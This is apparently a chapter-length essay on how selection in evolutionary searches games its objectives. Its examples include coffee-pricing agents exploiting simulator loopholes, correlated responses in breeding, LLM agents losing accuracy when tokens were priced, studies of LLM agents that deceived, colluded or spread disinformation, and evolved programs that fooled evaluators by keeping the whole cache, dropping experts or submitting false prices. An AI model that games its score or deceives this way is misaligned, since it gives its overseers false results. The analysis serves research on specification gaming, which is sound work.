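The program enforced the first rule with a simple penalty method. It inspected each string before play and assigned an arbitrary poor profit to any that would choose its lowest price twice in a row. To enforce the second rule, it drew lots whenever several brands chose their lowest price in the same week and raised the losers to their second-highest price.

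The brands then began to take turns promoting. A rule that restricts discounts can help the brands as a group, because each gets weeks in which its promotion has no direct competition. The brands also began to compete for those weeks. When Marks and colleagues added a fourth evolving brand, Hills Bros., the profits of the three larger brands fell considerably, although Hills Bros. itself earned little. It promoted often, and each promotion took a week that one of the others could have had.

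But the two rules covered only the lowest price. Agents still chose their two lowest prices so often that the simulated shoppers bought far more coffee than the real market could absorb.

### The limit on demand and the first seven weeks

MBA students had already found this weakness in Casper, which they had been playing as a management game for seven years. The game needed a limit on demand to stop them from behaving, as Midgley and colleagues put it, "as if consumers would bathe in coffee", and the evolved agents needed one too.

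To apply the new limit, the program compared average total sales over the previous seven weeks, about the usual interval between coffee purchases, with the historical average each week. If recent sales were higher, it reduced the current week's sales in proportion, so a recent average at 125 percent of the historical one meant dividing sales by 1.25. An agent could still win customers from its rivals, but the brands together could no longer sell unlimited coffee by keeping prices low.

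For Folgers, the cut to $1.87 reduces the margin to 0.4 times its old value, so sales must rise to 1/0.4 = 2.5 times their old volume for the cut to break even. Any limit that holds sales below that level makes the cut unprofitable, however much shoppers want to buy at the lower price.

A seven-week average needs seven weeks of sales, so the program left demand unlimited in weeks 1 to 7 and began enforcing the limit in week 8. With four actions, nobody noticed a problem because sales never reached saturation in those first weeks. Human managers often used the four prices, and Marks and colleagues presume that these managers had already learned not to flood the market. The list of actions therefore unintentionally included part of the missing constraint.

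The expanded list of eight actions included the deepest promotion observed for each brand. The lowest available price fell from $1.87 to $1.62 for Folgers, from $1.96 to $1.60 for Maxwell House and from $1.89 to $1.64 for Chock Full O'Nuts. Managers had charged these prices only occasionally, but an agent could charge them repeatedly. The agents soon exploited this by pricing low and building up large profits before the limit took effect.

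The Folgers simplification explains only part of this. At $1.62, sales would be 7.9 times those at $2.59, which would certainly flood the market. But the margin would be only 23 cents, so profit would be 1.5 times the profit at $2.59, a smaller gain than at $1.87. With a constant elasticity, the most profitable price is about $1.80. The calculation shows why deep discounts are profitable while demand is unlimited, but explaining why the very lowest prices made the difference would require the full model, with its rivals and promotions.

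An agent that remembers only last week can't count the seven weeks before the limit takes effect. It could still exploit them by starting from a sequence of market states that never recurs, or by pricing low throughout and letting higher early profits make up for lower ones later. Suppose that Folgers charges $1.87 in all 50 weeks, and that from week 8 the limit holds its sales to 2.3 times the old volume. (This again ignores rivals and the shop's rules.) If one unit is a week's ordinary profit at $2.59, Folgers earns 7 × 1.68 in the first seven weeks and 43 × 0.92 afterwards. The total is 51.3, slightly more than the 50 it would earn by staying at $2.59, even though the low price is less profitable once the limit applies.

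Marks and colleagues closed the loophole by treating weeks 1 to 7 as a calibration period, which the agents still play but whose profits don't count. In the example, the low price now yields 43 × 0.92 = 39.6, less than the 43 earned without it. Early sales still enter the running average, so an agent that floods the market in week 5 gains nothing and faces a tighter limit in week 8. In principle, this gives agents a slight incentive to sell little in the uncounted weeks, because they would then face a looser limit in week 8. Midgley, Marks and Kunchamwar later proposed deliberately using a genetic algorithm to help check simulations of this kind.

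### Removing illegal strategies from the first generation

The penalty for breaking the shop's rules worked well enough with short strings but poorly with longer ones. A random four-action string has 16 entries for states in which it has just charged its lowest price, and each repeats that price with probability 1/4. The chance that none does is $(3/4)^{16}$, or about 1 in 100. In the run that Midgley and colleagues plotted for Folgers, the last rule-breaking string disappeared after the 44th generation.

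With a fourth brand there are 64 such entries, and the chance that a random string is legal drops to about 1 in 100 million. Marks and colleagues found that with four brands or eight actions, every string in the starting population was illegal. Every illegal string received the same poor score, whether it broke the rule once or thirty times, so selection couldn't favour those with fewer violations. Crossover didn't produce legal strings either, so the search depended on mutation to produce one by chance. Some of these simulations already took up to 36 hours.

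To remedy this, Marks and colleagues discarded illegal strings from the initial population before the first game, which they call filtering. They compared 50 filtered and 50 unfiltered runs of the original model with three brands and four actions. The average Folgers agent caught up with the best after about 20 generations with filtering, compared with about 72 without it.

### What evolved after the repairs

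Marks and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times from different starting populations, with eight actions, separate populations and the seven-week repair in place. Three patterns of competition accounted for 44 of the runs. In each pattern, two or three of the eight actions made up most of each brand's play, 77 percent on average.

| Pattern | Runs | Folgers, weekly profit | Maxwell House, weekly profit | Chock Full O'Nuts, weekly profit |
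|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | $881 | $880 | $646 |
| 2 | 11 | $897 | $1,085 | $735 |
| 3 | 7 | $931 | $1,120 | $622 |

Chock Full O'Nuts behaved much the same in all three patterns, alternating between a high price and an advertised low one, much as human managers did. Folgers alternated the same way in the second pattern and mixed three main actions in the other two. Maxwell House varied most. Its profits differed by more than a quarter between patterns under identical rules, so a single run would have been a poor guide to what this objective produces.

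The Maxwell House agent charged $2.33 in 92 percent of weeks, with features in 79 percent of stores. For the eight-action runs, Marks and colleagues had defined a "low" price as one below $2.20 that a majority of stores featured, so at $2.33 the agent could advertise almost permanently without triggering the shop's rules. They point out that this action escapes the constraint but don't call it an exploit, and it may not be one, since human managers had used the same combination at times. Still, a chain that promotes one major brand at a time seems unlikely to feature Maxwell House nearly every week, so the threshold probably captured only part of the chain's policy.

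The repairs in the first project were also incomplete. Even with the shop's rules and the demand limit, some runs converged on low prices for every brand. Midgley and colleagues speculated that further institutional constraints prevent this in real markets, so they left those results out of the paper. In the runs they presented, brands alternated between high and low prices roughly as in the historical record. This resemblance is weak evidence that the model was right, because they had added constraints until the behaviour looked realistic and then excluded the runs that didn't.

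Marks (2011) later measured the resemblance in *Choosing the Right Model*. He labelled each price as high or low, counted how often each short sequence of market states occurred, and added up the differences in these counts between two records. The resulting distance ranges from 0, when the records contain the same sequences equally often, to 96, when they have none in common. Three evolved runs from a 1995 version of the model were 82, 68 and 68 from the historical record, but only 66, 60 and 30 from one another. Only about 5 percent of pairs of random series are less than 80 apart, so two of the runs resembled the historical record more than chance would explain, and the third did not.

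### Sophisticated agents against naive ones

An agent's score in coevolution doesn't show whether it has improved, because its opponents change too. Marks and colleagues therefore tested evolved agents against opponents from an earlier generation. They took the best agent for each brand after 8 generations, which they called naive, and played the three against one another. They then replaced one with that brand's best agent after 100 generations, which they called sophisticated, and measured the change in weekly profit. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

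If evolution had produced generally better managers, the newcomer should have earned more than the agent it replaced. Only Chock Full O'Nuts did, gaining about $82 a week. Folgers earned $15 less and Maxwell House $20 less, drops that Marks and colleagues put at between 2.5 and 5 percent of profit.

They first suspected that useful responses to naive opponents might have disappeared through genetic drift. In a small population, a gene can vanish or spread to every member by chance, whatever its value, and only some of the 25 strings became parents in each generation. Drift weakens as populations grow, so they repeated the test with 250 strings per brand. This increased the number of three-way contests per generation a thousandfold and lengthened the simulations from days to weeks.

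The larger populations did no better. After 80 generations all three sophisticated agents earned less than the second-generation agents they replaced, with shortfalls of $28 for Folgers, $518 for Maxwell House and $191 for Chock Full O'Nuts. After 160 generations the shortfalls were $87, $513 and $24. Marks and colleagues concluded that their results didn't support the explanation of drift in a small population, and left the problem unsolved. Their suggestions included repeatedly reintroducing strings from earlier generations and giving each agent paired chromosomes, so that a currently useless response could survive as a recessive gene.

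A likely cause is that most of the lookup table goes unused. Midgley and colleagues had observed that as play converges, fewer actions occur and selection acts on fewer positions in the string. Once all three brands use only two or three actions each, most market states never arise, so a terrible response to one of them doesn't lower an agent's score. When a naive opponent then does something unusual, the agent has to use one of these untested responses. A larger population wouldn't prevent this, because unused entries don't affect any agent's score.

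Marks and colleagues wanted agents that could cope with a change in competition, such as a naive newcomer to the market. But the profit score, averaged over games against current rivals, left out this requirement, and nothing in the later generations tested for it.

### The comparison with human managers

Midgley and colleagues also tested their first agents against history. They let an evolved agent run one brand for 52 weeks while the other brands repeated what they had actually done, and compared its profit with that of the human managers. For Folgers 23 of the 25 agents did better than the managers, and for Chock Full O'Nuts 22 did. The best agent more than doubled the managers' profit for both brands. Maxwell House, the market leader, was harder to beat. Only two agents managed it, the better of them by about 20 percent. (Marks and colleagues later summarised this less favourably, writing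 that the best agents only came close to equalling the market leader.)

This result is fair evidence that a 134-bit table evolved against other tables can handle a sequence of opponents' moves that didn't occur in its training. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were better managers. Rivals in the test couldn't respond, so a brand could keep undercutting them. The best of 25 agents also looks better than a typical one, partly because the researchers chose it by its results in the same test.

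The more serious problem is that Casper calculated both sides' profits. If it overstated the return on frequent promotion, selection would favor agents that promote too often, and the test would then overstate their profits. The best agents did keep prices low and promote more often than the managers, while the worst Folgers agent behaved much like the human manager. Because the agents were bred and judged with the same model, the comparison can't distinguish skill from exploiting the model's errors.

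The agents' results against one another are more suspicious. In those runs, the Folgers agent cut its price in 37 of 50 weeks, whereas the human managers had promoted in 14 weeks of the year, and simulated profits were about 3.5 to 9.7 times the historical averages. It is hard to believe professional managers were missing nine-tenths of the available profit. Midgley and colleagues considered several explanations for the heavy promotion, including the agents' short memory and small choice of prices, but thought the most likely was that the simulation left out institutional constraints. Managers probably negotiated promotions with the chain for about thirteen weeks at a time, so they couldn't respond to a competitor's discount the following week. They also had to share profits with the retailer, which the score didn't include.

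An earlier working paper by Cooper, Marks and Midgley (1995) claims only that the agents beat the managers' record "in the limited tests we can feasibly conduct". The published article's abstract omits this qualification.

Marks and colleagues then ran an experiment that makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Until then, the agents had chosen from actions that human managers had used, so they had benefited from decades of managerial experience. To measure how much that experience helped, the researchers replaced these with eight random actions, the same for each brand, with prices between $1.60 and $2.80. They expected profits to fall, but profits rose steeply. In the two patterns that covered 31 of the 50 runs, Folgers earned about $2,000 a week and Chock Full O'Nuts between $1,150 and $1,200. Maxwell House earned $2,801 a week in one pattern and $3,244 in the other, around three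 times its earlier profit.

The agents did this by promoting sparingly and charging high prices most of the time. Marks and colleagues wondered whether they had been lucky with the random list, whether the model was wrong, or whether managers had "learned" to be too competitive. Results from the first set of agents had suggested roughly the opposite, that managers should promote more. The two conclusions don't strictly conflict, since one brand can gain by discounting while its rivals keep their prices unchanged, and all brands can gain if none of them discounts. But it is uncomfortable that the advice changed so much with the list of permitted prices.

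A fault in the model is the most plausible of the three explanations. The random list included prices of $2.60, $2.70 and $2.80 for every brand, but the highest price in the data was $2.59 for Maxwell House and $2.49 for Chock Full O'Nuts. For these two brands, the model was predicting how shoppers would respond to prices they had never seen. Marks and colleagues also pointed out that the simulation left out another constraint, which is that shoppers can buy coffee on sale at another supermarket when it costs too much at one.

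## How selection on one trait changes another that nobody scores

The coffee agents profited from specific loopholes, such as seven weeks in which nothing limited demand. But agents can also get worse without finding a loophole, if a quality missing from the score tends to vary with one that is scored. Animal breeders know this problem. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes unintended declines in fertility during 40 years of selection for milk production. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* warns that breeding for production may especially harm the traits that breeders leave out of their goal.

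### Lande's equation

Biologists call such a change a correlated response. They usually predict it with an equation named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, who described how to measure selection on several traits at once with Stevan Arnold in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). For one generation of selection, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf G\,\boldsymbol\beta.$$

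Here $\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}$ is the vector of changes in each trait's population average. The selection gradient $\boldsymbol\beta$ measures how steeply relative fitness (an individual's fitness divided by the population average) rises with each trait when the other traits stay fixed. The diagonal entries of the genetic covariance matrix $\mathbf G$ measure each trait's heritable variation, and the other entries measure how much the heritable parts of two traits vary together, often because some of the same genes affect both.

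For two traits, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar z_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2, \qquad \Delta\bar z_2 = G_{12}\beta_1 + G_{22}\beta_2.$$

If only the first trait affects fitness, $\beta_2$ is zero, but the second trait still changes by $G_{12}\beta_1$. It rises if the covariance is positive, falls if it is negative, and doesn't change, apart from drift, if it is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes relies on a shared resource limit. A correlated response needs only the covariance, and it can help or hurt the designer.

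Turkeys provide realistic numbers. *Genetic background of walking ability and its relationship with leg defects* estimates a heritability of 0.42 for an early body weight and 0.23 for walking ability in one male line, with a genetic correlation of −0.43 between them. If we measure each trait in its own standard deviations, the heritabilities are the diagonal entries of $\mathbf G$, and the covariance is

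$$G_{12} = -0.43\sqrt{0.42 \times 0.23} \approx -0.134.$$

Suppose a breeder selects only on weight, so that a bird one standard deviation heavier than average has 50 percent more offspring than average ($\beta_1 = 0.5$). In one generation, weight rises by 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 standard deviations and walking ability falls by 0.134 × 0.5 = 0.067. If $\mathbf G$ stayed the same for ten generations, the birds would be 2.1 standard deviations heavier and their walking ability would be 0.67 standard deviations lower. The breeder could hold walking ability steady by also selecting for it with $\beta_2 \approx 0.29$, but weight would then rise by only about 0.17 standard deviations per generation.

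The assumption of a constant $\mathbf G$ is doubtful over many generations. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a three-generation experiment that selected only on plant height. Height correlated positively with twelve scent compounds and three measures of flower size, so the equation predicted that all of these would increase in the line bred for tallness and decrease in the line bred for shortness. Most of the scent compounds changed in the predicted direction, although about half of the predictions were too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Flower size instead increased in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one. The estimated genetic variance in height also fell to about 2.8 cm² in the tall line, compared with about 23 cm² in the control line.

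Breeders also can't include traits in the matrix that they haven't measured. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that correlations with unmeasured traits can make a population evolve in the opposite direction to the one predicted. It also lists the equation's idealised assumptions, including an infinite, sexually reproducing population. A population of a few dozen prompts, each copied from a single parent, is far from this, so for language-model agents the equation is more useful for explaining evolution than for predicting it.

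### Twenty agents in a market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a correlated response in a population of language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each time. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off, so any working had to appear in the answer itself.

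The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The first 20 prompts were variations on two plain sentences, which told the model it was an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a numeric answer. To mutate a prompt, the researchers had the same model rewrite it "with variation", which could mean adding or removing constraints or changing the framing. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model received information about payments, bankruptcy or earlier results.

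Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other charged one unit per output token (roughly a word or part of one) and had no fine for errors. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a mutated copy of one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round replaced it, starting with a new balance of 1,000.

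A third, neutral condition did not use money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. This condition shows how far prompts change through repeated rewriting alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

### What the payment rules rewarded

If $a$ is an agent's accuracy and $t$ the number of tokens it writes per round, its expected profit per round is

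$$100 - 500(1-a) \quad\text{with fines for errors,}\qquad 100 - t \quad\text{with charges for tokens.}$$

With fines, an agent needed 80 percent accuracy to break even. The first agents got 37 percent of the problems right, so they lost an average of 215 units a round. A wrong answer cost 400 units, net of the payment for submitting, so three errors in a row were enough to bankrupt a new agent.

When agents are charged for tokens, they break even at 100 tokens per round, regardless of accuracy. The first agents used 309 tokens on average. An agent that used that many every round would lose 209 units each time, have 164 left after four rounds and be bankrupt after the fifth.

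| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to 25 | Founding lineages left | Share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Both markets improved the trait they priced. But in the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell until nine in ten answers were wrong. Agents in that market were still losing an average of 60 units a round when the runs ended, so selection would probably have kept shortening their answers in longer runs.

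Accuracy fell because more accurate agents tended to use more tokens. Average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and between 0.78 and 0.82 within each condition. Language models tend to do better at arithmetic when they write out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. Selection didn't act against accuracy itself, since a prompt that produced correct answers in 90 tokens would have earned exactly as much as one that produced wrong answers in 90. But short, correct answers were presumably rare.

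In terms of Lande's equation, the selection gradient was negative for tokens and zero for accuracy, so accuracy fell because it covaried positively with tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues don't estimate $\mathbf G$ or $\boldsymbol\beta$, though, and their correlation describes how agents behaved, which isn't quite the same as what they passed on. Since the prompt was the only lasting difference between agents, most of the correlation probably comes from the text that offspring copied.

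The relation between the traits also differed between the two markets. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for every 100 tokens lost in one and rose by 44 points for every 100 tokens gained in the other. This may be partly because accuracy couldn't fall much further once it approached zero. A single covariance estimated from the starting population would not have predicted this difference.

The evolved prompts in the market that charged for tokens included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". Those in the market that fined errors included "Double-check your calculations" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". None of the phrases that Pilgrim and colleagues quote from the token market instructs the agent to give a wrong answer or mentions saving money.

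### Separating selection from the rewriting model's habits

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent even though nothing rewarded it. The rise isn't statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.12), but it is large, and token use rose too. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which would lead to longer working and better answers.

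This possible bias strengthens the finding about the token market, because selection there had to overcome it. Final accuracy was 10 percent in the token market, compared with 67 percent in the neutral runs (p = 0.005).

The same bias weakens the finding about the market that fined errors. Accuracy rose by 57 points there and by 29 in the neutral runs, which had no selection. We can't simply subtract 29 from 57 to get the effect of selection, because a run with fines created only about 19 new prompts after the founders, compared with about 48 in a neutral run, so the effects of rewriting had less chance to accumulate. Accuracy still ended significantly higher than in the neutral runs, but token use didn't. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use where errors were fined.

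The family trees support this. The token market and the neutral condition replaced almost the same number of agents, about two per round, so chance alone should have eliminated founding lineages at similar rates. Yet in eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. A few founders probably gave somewhat shorter answers than the rest and were still solvent when the others went bankrupt around the fifth round.

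### Is this specification gaming?

The agents in the token market were cheap and nearly always wrong, which looks like specification gaming. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to reward hacking but argue that the case is different because they specified no reward function and the agents had no memory, feedback or knowledge of the payment rule. In their view, a collective process changed two correlated traits, and no individual agent exploited a specification.

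This describes the agents well, but it would make the term "specification gaming" too narrow for evolved systems. Sims's creatures didn't know about their speed score either, and their falling over is still a standard example. The rules on payment and bankruptcy acted as an objective, because they determined which prompts survived and which had offspring. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The token market is therefore a case of specification gaming in the usual broad sense. The experiment does rule out scheming by the agents, because they didn't know of any score to game.

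The researchers left errors unpunished on purpose, which is a better reason for hesitation. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that longer reasoning improves it. The result is still degenerate for a customer who wants correct sums.

The result is easy to interpret because the researchers chose a known correlation, but it doesn't show how often selection on an ordinary commercial score would damage a trait that nobody had thought to check. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers used a pilot to calibrate settings such as the mutation instruction and the number of rounds. An agent with a calculator would need few tokens to answer correctly, so the correlation and the resulting collapse might disappear.

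Customers who check the answers they get would also stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this but point out that in some fields nobody can verify the work, or nobody does.

No condition priced both traits, and combining the two rules at these prices would bankrupt every agent. The accurate agents from the end of the first market would earn 100 a round, pay 30 in expected fines and 443 for tokens, and so lose 373. The agents from the token market would lose 510, so selection would still favour the accurate agents.

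### Agents that know what they are competing for

Pilgrim and colleagues compare their experiment with three earlier ones in which language models also developed unwanted behaviour under competition. In two of these, the agents knew their goal and could reason about how to reach it.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities and costs. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. The objective was to win, with no constraint that the statements be true. After a session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once.

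When the six models had no explicit permission to deceive, their win rates rose from between 2 and 10 percent before the rewrite to between 20 and 48 percent after it. The share of turns containing deception also rose for every model, from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5. But at least 84 percent of sessions had contained a falsehood before any rewriting, so the process mostly increased deception that was already present. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common, but one rewrite after one session can't establish that. Their results for agents steered towards honesty are also hard to interpret. With this steering, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and deceived in a smaller share of turns, but the auditing model counted more false claims per session than under neutral guidance.

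Midgley and colleagues thought their coffee agents would have colluded on price if total demand had been fixed. Tian (2026) studied price collusion in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, using two GPT-5.2 sellers that were told to maximise profit and could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. Another language model reviewed the records from four simulated markets and revised a shared strategy prompt three times. The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before the first revision. Afterwards their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level (p = 0.03), but total profit didn't change significantly. The revised prompts recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor, following its price upwards and avoiding ties.

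Tian interprets this as the discovery of tacit collusion, and the behaviour did carry over to four new markets. However, the revising model's task was to raise aggregate profit, and both sellers received the same prompt. Coordinated pricing is close to what the model was asked to produce, and the objective leaves out the buyers' interest in competition. Two firms that each optimised their own prompt for their own profit might not get the same result.

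In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves instead of their prompts. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The score measured the audience's approval, so truth affected it only if the audience noticed a falsehood.

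Harmful content became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts trained with audience comments. They won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Many other increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, for example, rose from 2.3 to at most 2.6 percent. *Moloch's Bargain* pairs this 14 percent relative increase with a 6.3 percent gain in sales in its abstract, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3 percent increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent.

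The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent with the second method while the posts became slightly more popular. The audience and the score were the same as for Qwen. In Lande's terms, the covariance between approval and disinformation seems to have had a different sign in the two models. A designer who had tested only Llama would have concluded that leaving disinformation out of the score was harmless.

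## How evolved programs exploit a requirement the evaluator does not check

The agents in these experiments could affect their scores only through the answers or messages they produced. An evolved program has more ways to affect its score because it runs inside the software that scores it. It can return the wrong amount of output, skip part of the job, or supply numbers that the scorer uses in its calculation. Researchers who use language models to evolve programs for computer systems have seen all three.

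### One round of program evolution

In this kind of search, the individual is a piece of source code and a language model supplies the variation. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe how this works in OpenEvolve, an open-source engine similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Each round has six steps:

1. The engine picks a parent program from an archive, with better odds for programs that are recent or score highly.
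2. It writes a prompt containing the parent's full text and a few other programs from the archive.
3. A language model replies with an edit, usually in the form of a "diff", which lists passages to replace and their replacements.
4. The engine applies the edit to produce a child program.
5. An evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The engine stores the child if its slot in the archive is empty or holds a program with a lower score.

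The archive is a grid whose slots stand for different lengths and styles of code, so a mediocre program can survive if it is unlike the others. This is the MAP-Elites method, which also produced the robot that walked on its elbows. Several archives, called "islands", evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange programs.

The method is cheap when the evaluator is fast. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve and two similar engines to ten problems in computer systems. They report that 100 rounds typically took one to eight hours and cost no more than $30.

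A requirement influences selection only if it affects the fifth step. Even if the designer states it in the prompt or a code comment, a child that ignores it still enters the archive if the evaluator gives it a high score. Cheng and colleagues consider systems problems well suited to this method partly because correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer schedules every task it receives. Such a check may take only a line or two of code, but somebody has to realise it is needed. One of their load balancers exploited the absence of a very similar check.

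### A cache policy that kept everything

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. This KV cache lets the model use earlier text without processing it again, but for a long prompt it can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues wanted a policy that discards most of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible. At their strictest setting, the policy had to discard 88 percent of the tokens, which left about 490 from a 4,096-token prompt.

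Each evolved program gave every token an importance score and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator removed the rest from the cache and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that involve finding and using information in long prompts.

The selection function ended with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The first part rearranges the token positions so that the `k` highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. For example, if five tokens have scores of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 2 and the budget is two, the rearranged list ends with the positions of the 9 and the 7, and `[-k:]` cuts off the other three. In two of four runs, the language model's edits deleted `[-k:]`. The function then returned every position, and the evaluator removed nothing.

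The intended goal was accuracy with a small cache, but the evaluator never compared the number of returned positions with the budget. Both programs scored 95.6, almost matching the model's 95.7 with its full cache. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and retested the programs, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The better one was slightly worse than two existing hand-designed methods, which scored 69.2 and 70.6.

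The evaluator checked that a program would run, tested it on a small sample of RULER, and then tested the programs that passed on a larger sample. The extra stages didn't catch programs that keep the whole cache, because both samples measured the same thing and such programs do well on any sample.

The programs with identical false scores also differed greatly in quality. Once a program keeps every token, its importance scores no longer affect the result, so selection can't favor better formulas. Likewise, selection couldn't improve the unused entries in the coffee managers' lookup tables.

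This exploit was also much easier to reach than a real improvement, because it required only one small deletion. The best valid policy that Poudel and colleagues developed scored 84.6 and required a different kind of formula, which combined three signals about how much attention each token receives. The program's interface documented all three signals, but none of the four 500-round runs produced a program that used any of them.

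### A load balancer that ignored most of the experts

Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Heavily used experts can overload the processors (GPUs) that hold them while other GPUs sit idle. Cheng and colleagues wanted a program that quickly decides how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU should hold each copy, so that all the GPUs do similar amounts of work.

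The score weighted the program's speed and load balance equally. Balance was the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfect balance was 1. Neither term required the program to place every expert on a GPU.

A program can improve its balance score by leaving out experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three experts must process 90, 20 and 20 tokens on two GPUs. If the first expert has one GPU to itself and the other two share the second, the average load is 65 and the maximum is 90, so the balance is 65/90, or 0.72. A program that gives the first expert no work leaves 20 tokens on each GPU and achieves a perfect balance.

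One evolved program assigned zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. Cheng and colleagues say it achieved high load balance, but they don't give its score or a corrected score. To prevent this, they required at least one copy of every expert.

The best reported program achieves about the same balance as the existing methods, 0.66. It computes the placement in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for an unpublished program from a frontier AI lab and 693 for an open-source one from DeepSeek. The legitimate gain was therefore in speed, not in the balance that the exploit had appeared to improve.

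### Schedules that were nearly empty and plans with false prices

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports exploits in an existing set of benchmark tasks. The paper examined 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. All runs used GPT-5 mini.

In one task, a program chooses the order in which a database executes 300 transactions. Transactions that use the same data delay one another, so a good order finishes the whole set sooner and gives a higher throughput. But the scorer accepted schedules that left transactions out. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of the 300 and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

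In another task, Cloudcast, a program plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted with its plan, and never checked that data against the network it had given the program. Some programs submitted false prices, so the simulator calculated only a fraction of the true cost.

A Cloudcast plan of this kind can deliver all the data, so it passes a completeness check, and running the program again produces the same false price. The evaluator does not require the prices to come from the real network. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes an evaluator designed to prevent a similar substitution in programs that train language models. When it runs a program, that evaluator inserts its own data settings and loss function, overriding any changes to them.

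Oved and colleagues report the ratio of the best evolved score to the score from independent sampling, in which the language model writes each program from the task description without seeing earlier attempts. For the search method EvoX, removing the exploit reduced this ratio from 1.08 to 1.05, so the false prices accounted for more than a third of its apparent advantage on Cloudcast.

### How one exploit takes over a population

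An exploit has to appear only once, because selection then copies it. Two-way tournament selection is a simple case. The algorithm draws two individuals at random and copies the one with the higher score. Suppose that a share $x$ of the population has the exploit and that it outscores everything else. The copy lacks the exploit only if both individuals lack it, which has probability $(1-x)^2$. The expected share in the next generation is therefore

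$$x' = 1-(1-x)^2.$$

Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* shows that a form of selection by rank is equivalent on average and derives the same rule for it. Each generation squares the share of individuals without the exploit, so after $t$ generations the exploit's share is $1-(1-x_0)^{2^t}$, where $x_0$ is its starting share. If one individual in 100 starts with the exploit, the exploit's share grows to 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72, 92 and 99.4 percent over nine generations.

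*On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines takeover time as the time the best solution needs to fill the population when selection is the only operator. Goldberg and Deb estimate that a single copy among $n$ individuals needs $\log_2 n + \log_2(\ln n)$ generations. That is about 9 generations for a population of 100 and 16 or 17 for a population of 10,000, so a population a hundred times larger delays takeover by less than eight generations.

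The size of an exploit's advantage makes no difference in a tournament, but it matters a great deal if the odds of reproducing are proportional to the score. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of exploits to other programs by the ratio of their scores. An exploit that scores five times as much as everything else goes from 1 percent of the population to more than 99 percent in six generations, while one that scores 5 percent more takes 189 generations.

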